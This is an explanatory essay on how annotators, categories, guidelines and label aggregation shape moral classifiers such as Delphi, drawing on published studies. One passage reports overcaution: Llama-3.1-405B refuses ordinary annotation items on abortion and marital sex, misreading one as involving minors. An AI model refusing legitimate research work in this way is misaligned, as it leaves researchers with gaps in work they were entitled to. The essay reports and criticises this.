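Delphi's 1.7 million training examples contain far fewer than 1.7 million opinions. Nearly nine-tenths of the examples come from Social Chemistry. Forbes and colleagues report that 137 crowd workers produced its 292,000 rules of thumb, an average of more than 2,000 each. Jiang and colleagues then used software to turn these rules into a larger number of examples. From "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", they generated the opposite rule, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with an answer that rejects it. They also combined actions with different amounts of context and rephrased them as questions. One worker's unusual view about lying for friends could therefore appear in the training data many times.

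Researchers also decide which cases to keep. Machidon and colleagues took 100 items from each of the five parts of ETHICS, choosing those whose answer seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than plausibility or wording. This filter is sensible, but it relies on the researchers' own idea of what counts as moral.

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) instead used a dictionary to find passages for *The Moralization Corpus*. The corpus contains 11,503 German passages from sources such as newspapers and parliamentary debates, and annotators marked those in which somebody uses moral values to support a demand. The researchers started with 130 words such as "freedom" and "guilt", expanded the list to 3,000, and searched for texts containing at least one. A search like this would probably miss "I told his boss he had been ill", because the sentence has no obviously moral word.

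None of these projects asked different groups of people to write scenarios on the same topics, so we don't know how much a classifier would differ if, say, employers had written the cases about lying to employers.

### The categories on offer

Machidon and colleagues gave their annotators ten principles from the philosopher Robert Audi's development of W. D. Ross's theory of duties. The list includes truthfulness, promise-keeping and gratitude but not loyalty, while moral foundations theory has a category for loyalty but none for honesty. If two teams had the same people annotate Mara's case, one using Audi's list and the other using moral foundations, those people would appear to care about honesty in the first dataset and loyalty in the second. Machidon and colleagues also had annotators choose principles only for everyday acts they judged wrong, so an annotator who accepted Mara's lie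 could not record why.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, recount that some early psychological theories of moral development dealt only with harm and individual justice. After spending time in India, the anthropologist Richard Shweder added two concerns: community, which includes hierarchy and interdependence, and divinity, which includes purity. Annotators who had only the earlier categories could not have recorded either. Categories can also reflect a disputed reading of philosophy, as when Moral Compass counted intention as deontology.

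The number of categories affects a classifier's measured accuracy. Delphi has three verdicts: good, discretionary (up to the individual) and bad. Fraser and colleagues report that an early version matched people's labels 80.4% of the time with all three verdicts, but 94.5% when its makers merged "good" with "discretionary". Jiang and colleagues defend the merger on the grounds that the boundary between those two is often unclear. But it also means that if Delphi calls Mara's lie good, the answer counts as correct even when people judged the lie discretionary.

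### What the guidelines teach

To test how training affects annotators, Becker and colleagues gave five people the same detailed instructions and the same 150 passages. Two student assistants, who had worked on the project for a few months, marked 23% to 24% of the passages as moralizing. Three experts with more than a year's experience marked 38% on average. The researchers think the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than the project's definition, and that people apply the broader definition as they become familiar with it.

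The experts also agreed with one another more than the students did. But the experts had spent at least a year learning the same definition, and one of them led the project, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. With only two students and three experts, individual differences could also explain some of the gap.

The corpus also suggests that procedure matters. About 45% of the passages in its test set are labelled "moralizing", compared with 18% in the training and development sets. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to three experts' review of test-set passages that earlier annotators had rejected, in which they relabelled 278. A classifier trained on the training set would learn a narrower idea of moralizing than the one it is tested on.

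These figures come from annotators who judged whether a writer was moralizing, not whether an act in a dilemma was wrong. Guidelines could plausibly shift verdicts on Mara's lie too, for example by teaching annotators that any deception counts as harm, but to measure this, researchers would have to give different guidelines to similar annotators.

### The people who labelled Delphi's data

Fraser and colleagues collected what the makers of Delphi's source datasets had published about their workers:

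| Source | White | Age | At least some college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 89% | 66% under 40 | 80% |
| Moral Stories | 77% | 56% under 40 | 89% |
| Social Bias Frames | 82% | average of 36 | not given |
| ETHICS | not given | not given | not given |

The workers were fairly evenly split between men and women, and nearly half of those for Social Chemistry described themselves as middle class. None of the datasets recorded the workers' politics. Surveys have found that American workers on Mechanical Turk lean more Democratic than the country as a whole, but this may not be true of those who wrote for Delphi's sources.

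To test whether Delphi's answers reflected the outlook of people like these, Fraser and colleagues adapted three psychology questionnaires. The first measures how much people base morality on autonomy (personal rights and freedoms), community or divinity. The second covers the five moral foundations. The third measures two parts of utilitarianism: impartial beneficence, the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, and instrumental harm, the belief that one may harm some people for a greater good.

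People answer such questionnaires on a scale, such as from "never" to "always", but Delphi can output only good, neutral or bad. For most items, the researchers therefore wrote ten versions of each statement. Delphi earned one point for each output that matched that of somebody who fully held the value in question, and half a point for each neutral output. It scored 3.5 out of 10 on whether being a religious tradition makes an action right, and 8 out of 10 on whether betraying your group makes an action wrong.

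Delphi scored highest on autonomy, followed by divinity and then community. Among the moral foundations, it scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. Its answers agreed with every item on impartial beneficence and with none on instrumental harm. Other studies have linked an emphasis on autonomy to younger Americans, an emphasis on care and fairness to liberals, and impartial beneficence to Democrats. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi reflects the morality of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who supplied most of its labels.

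The match fits the researchers' prediction, but several of Delphi's answers to specific cases do not. People who stress autonomy tend to accept acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it. Delphi classified all five examples of this kind as wrong. It also classified 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. It rejected every statement in favour of instrumental harm but accepted diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five. It also contradicted itself, rejecting both the claim that a religious tradition "can never be wrong" and the claim that it "may be wrong".

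The questionnaires are decent evidence that Delphi's verdicts lean liberal. They are weaker evidence that the annotators caused the lean, because Delphi's underlying language model had already learned from a great deal of other text. Giving the same questionnaires to the annotators and to the language model before its moral training would help separate the two influences.

### Which people the models resemble

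Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, compared 11 general language models directly with annotators. They used 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry, each rated by 50 people from a pool of 100. The public dataset doesn't include the annotators' gender, age or income, so the researchers got these from its creators.

Each annotator had estimated how many people would agree with a rule, choosing from five options that ran from under 1% to over 90%. The models answered the same question. For each group of annotators, the researchers took the most common answer and counted how many steps separated it from the model's answer. If women most often chose "75%–90%" for "It is wrong to lie to an employer" and a model chose "over 90%", the distance would be 1. They then averaged the distances over all the rules to find the group closest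 to each model.

| Characteristic | Closest group |
|---|---|
| Gender | women for six models, men for five |
| Age | 18–29 for nine models, 30–39 for two |
| Income | $75,000–100,000 for eight models, under $30,000 for three |

All 11 models were also closest to people who had never married and had no children, which probably reflects the age pattern. Gender showed no clear pattern. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that the models align with younger and wealthier adults. The claim about wealth is doubtful, since three models were closest to the lowest earners and none were closest to people earning over $100,000.

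The age pattern is more consistent, but the models provide little independent evidence for it because all of them were compared with the same 100 people. Only 11 of those people were aged 50 to 69, so on average five or six of them rated each rule. The most common answer in such a small group depends heavily on chance, especially as agreement among all the annotators was no better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, of −0.03). The published ranking also doesn't show how large the gaps between age groups were. Small gaps would mean little, because adding a description to each answer option was enough to raise one model's average distance from people's answers on one set of rules from 0.77 to 2.56.

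Also, someone who thinks Mara's lie is fine can still estimate that 90% of people would condemn it. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, so their estimates are some evidence of their own views, but only indirect evidence. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may not resemble the same groups.

### Combining the verdicts

Given the phrase "Aborting a baby", an early version of Delphi produced "It's murder" and a later one "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal. The poll was about law, but people evidently disagree about the morality too, and a user who saw either of Delphi's outputs would not learn of this disagreement.

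Fraser and colleagues suggest that the diversity of opinion disappeared when researchers averaged several annotations into one label. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the rules in Social Chemistry, Delphi's largest source, were labelled by only one person, as Galarnyk and colleagues note, so there was nothing to average. If the training data contains both sides of a dispute, the loss happens later, when the model outputs only its most likely answer. Keeping every annotator's label would therefore not be enough. Designers would also have to change what the model predicts, for instance by modelling individual annotators.

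The rule for combining labels can matter a great deal when annotators mark which values a text expresses. Suppose three people read Mara's story, and each has a 30% chance of marking it as being about loyalty, independently of the others. The chance that the final label includes loyalty is then

- 66% if one annotator is enough (1 − 0.7³)
- 22% if a majority must agree (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³)
- 3% if all three must agree (0.3³).

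The rule for combining annotators' labels can also affect comparisons between people and models. Bulla and colleagues concluded that language models are better than people at recognising moral values in text. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) objects that their strict majority vote left only the less ambiguous cases, and notes that other researchers count a value as present if at least one annotator marks it. The paper instead uses a statistical model of how the annotators disagree.

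### Delphi's errors about rights and customs

Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to test Delphi for prejudice. They turned the declaration into 38 templates, such as "{people} have the right to own property", and filled each with 213 identities, such as "poor people", to make 8,094 statements. They assumed that everyone should have every right, and counted any output that didn't affirm the right as a failure. Delphi failed 1.3% of the time. The table breaks this down by type of identity, with failure counts calculated from the published percentages.

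| Type of identity | Statements | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 494 | 30 | 6.1% |
| Continent of origin | 304 | 9 | 3.0% |
| Country of origin | 2,546 | 46 | 1.8% |
| Politics | 190 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Nationality | 722 | 7 | 1.0% |
| Race and ethnicity | 798 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Disability, religion or appearance | 1,976 | 6 | 0.3% |
| Gender, sexual orientation or personality | 1,064 | 0 | 0% |

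Delphi failed most often on poor, homeless and lower-class people and on people from regions in conflict, including the Middle East. It also failed on some privileged groups, such as wealthy people, but less often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers seldom mention privilege except to criticise it, so the model may have learned to associate words for privilege with criticism.

Some of these failures may not reflect prejudice. "People from North Korea have the right to own property" can be a moral claim or a doubtful description of what the North Korean government allows. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the failure rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%, or from 105 statements to about 16. They take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's hopes for equality, but it could equally mean that most of the original failures came from ambiguous wording. The remaining failures,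 such as those about homeless people, are harder to excuse.

A low failure rate doesn't rule out other prejudices, because few people would write that a group lacks human rights. Users of the public demonstration found errors with less formal queries, including "black people walking towards you at night", a situation that no article of the declaration covers.

Jiang and colleagues also found that Delphi makes mistakes about other cultures. It correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also classified eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. It seems to have applied American norms where its training data contained little about local customs. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur. A test like the one for human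 rights, with customs checked by people from each country, would measure the error rate.

### Repairing Delphi with more data

The two extensions of Delphi bring in different people's assumptions. For Delphi+, crowd workers corrected Delphi's answers to queries from the demonstration. The researchers used keywords to find about 13,000 queries on gender and 16,000 on race. Another 30,000 concerned other identities. At least three workers checked each query, and the researchers trained a new model on the resulting 200,000 examples and the original data.

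Failures on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% (105 failures) to 0.7% (about 57). With the "should" wording, they fell from 0.2% (about 16) to 0.1% (about eight).

The researchers' assumptions enter through the choice of topics and keywords. The public's enter through the queries, since many visitors were trying to provoke the system into saying something offensive. A group that neither the researchers nor the visitors thought of would benefit little. The crowd workers again supplied the verdicts, but this time they saw Delphi's answer first. People often leave a suggested answer alone unless it is clearly wrong, so some assumptions already in Delphi may have passed into the new data as human judgments. The researchers could have checked this by hiding Delphi's answer from some workers.

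### Repairing Delphi with rules

Delphi-Hybrid uses a solver to settle conflicts between Delphi's verdicts and rules based on Gert's principles. For "shooting a bear to save your child", Delphi judges the whole event, each of its two parts ("shooting a bear" and "save your child"), and paraphrases that GPT-3 writes, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear".

The system first uses COMET, a model trained on everyday common sense, to generate likely facts about the event, such as that the person had a gun and wanted protection. The system then counts the morally important terms in these facts and applies the rules to the counts. One rule gives "neutral" if the event seems to be more about protecting life than about killing. The solver then chooses which verdicts to keep, and the most common of these is the answer.

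The solver maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is that verdict's weight. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the solver drops at least one of the two verdicts and 0 if it keeps both. Dropping a verdict therefore subtracts its weight from the score but adds one point for every contradiction this resolves.

The real graph for the bear has more verdicts, but a simplified version with invented ones shows the method:

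| Verdict | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole event is neutral | Delphi | 3 |
| The paraphrase is neutral | Delphi | 3 |
| "Shooting a bear" is negative | Delphi | 1 |
| Killing makes the event negative | Gert's rule | 1 |

Suppose the rule contradicts Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and the paraphrase. Keeping all four verdicts scores 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8. Dropping the rule loses one point but gains two by resolving both contradictions, for a total of 9, the highest possible score. Two of the three remaining verdicts are neutral, so the answer is "neutral", as in the researchers' own example.

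If the rule also had a weight of 3, keeping everything would score 10 and dropping the rule would still score 9, so the rule would stay and the vote would be tied at two each. The answer depends on the weights, which Jiang and colleagues set. They gave a weight of 3 to Delphi's verdicts on the event and its paraphrases and 1 to everything else, because this worked well on their development data. When a rule conflicts with what Delphi learned from crowd workers, the crowd workers' judgments usually prevail.

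This repair brings in Gert's view of morality, the researchers' lists of important terms, and whatever COMET and GPT-3 learned about ordinary life. Jiang and colleagues say that they used Gert's principles to show the method is feasible, that they don't endorse them, and that other rules could replace them. Anyone can read the rules and weights and object to them, which is much harder to do with the 200,000 new examples in Delphi+.

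However, the researchers tested the hybrid system against the majority verdict of five annotators. If a rule had correctly overruled a prejudice that most annotators shared, the test would have counted this as an error. Someone who adds principles to correct popular opinion needs another way to check the results.

### Language models as annotators

A language model used as an annotator has no age, education or income to report, but we can compare its labels with people's. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, pairs of the three strongest models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 88.1% for pairs of people. A dataset labelled by those models would look more reliable than one labelled by people, though the extra agreement may only reflect similar training.

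A good overall score can also hide a serious weakness. The open model Gemma 12B matched the majority on 78.5% of all items, but on only 50.5% of those about which of two situations was better for overall welfare, about as well as guessing. A team that picked this model for its overall score and used it to compare welfare would get nearly random labels.

In the test of moralizing speech, the models had the same instructions as the people but marked 59% of the passages as moralizing, while the experts marked 38%. The models often marked a passage only because it contained a word such as "duty" or "responsibility", even in neutral descriptions and quotations. The students' labels agreed with the models' more than the experts' labels did, even though the students marked the fewest passages. Given how many passages each marked, a student and a model could agree on at most about 65% of them.

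Some models refuse to annotate certain topics. Llama-3.1-405B refused to estimate how many people agree that "It's okay to have an abortion". It also refused for "It's normal for married couples to have sexual relations", explaining that it could not help with sexual activity between adults and minors. Refusals were rare. With the simplest prompt, this model refused nine of the 400 rules and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B refused 20. But the refusals clustered on sex, abortion and mental health, so a company's safety training would leave gaps on these topics in a dataset annotated this way.

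Irrelevant details can affect the labels too. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) wrote each of 550 sentences in 27 versions that differed only in gender or pronoun, 14,850 in all. Models from six families, including GPT, Grok and DeepSeek, judged whether each sentence was fair or unfair, and their judgments differed significantly between versions. Changing "I" to "they" might reasonably matter, since a confession differs from an accusation, but changing Mara's name to Mark is a much weaker reason to judge her lie differently. Fitzgerald's older classifier never changed its verdict when names or genders changed, so a team can't assume that a newer model will be less sensitive to them.

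*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from most of the major companies with a nationally representative sample of people on the five moral foundations, and found larger differences as the models became more capable. This doesn't contradict the high scores that Machidon and colleagues found for the strongest models, because a model can agree with people about clear cases while giving less weight than they do to loyalty or authority. It could then disagree with them on Mara's case, where loyalty matters most.

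### Measuring what the data encode

A list of the annotators' ages and incomes shows who took part but not whether the choice of annotators affected the classifier's verdicts. To measure that, researchers would need to change one step of the process, keep the rest the same, and count how many verdicts change.

Two classifiers will disagree to some extent even if nothing important has changed, because each learned from different people's labels. Let d₁ be the proportion of new scenarios on which classifiers from two different processes disagree, and d₀ the proportion on which they disagree when researchers repeat the same process with new annotators from the same pool. The effect of the change is then roughly

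d₁ − d₀

Suppose a classifier trained on the judgments of people under 40 and one trained on those of people over 60 disagree on 18% of new scenarios, while two classifiers trained on separate groups of people under 40 disagree on 12%. The annotators' age would then account for about six percentage points of the disagreement. Researchers should also report which verdicts changed and in which direction, since a difference concentrated on duties to parents would matter more than one spread evenly over all topics.

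The same comparison would work for the other steps. Employers and employees could write scenarios on the same topics, annotators could work from Audi's principles or from moral foundations, and randomly chosen halves of one group could receive different guidelines. Researchers could also replace the human annotators with a language model, then with one from another company, and test each classifier on cases that people had judged.

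The groups would need to be much larger than those in the 400-rule study. Researchers would need about 400 people from each of two age groups to reliably detect a ten-percentage-point difference in the share who condemn Mara's lie. They could use fewer per scenario if they wanted only an average over many scenarios. The annotators should also fill in the moral questionnaires themselves, so that researchers can check whether the classifier's answers resemble the annotators' more than other people's.

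The rule for combining verdicts is the cheapest choice to test because it requires no new annotators. A team that has kept its annotators' individual votes can label the data by majority, by unanimity and by "at least one", then train a classifier on each set of labels and compare them.
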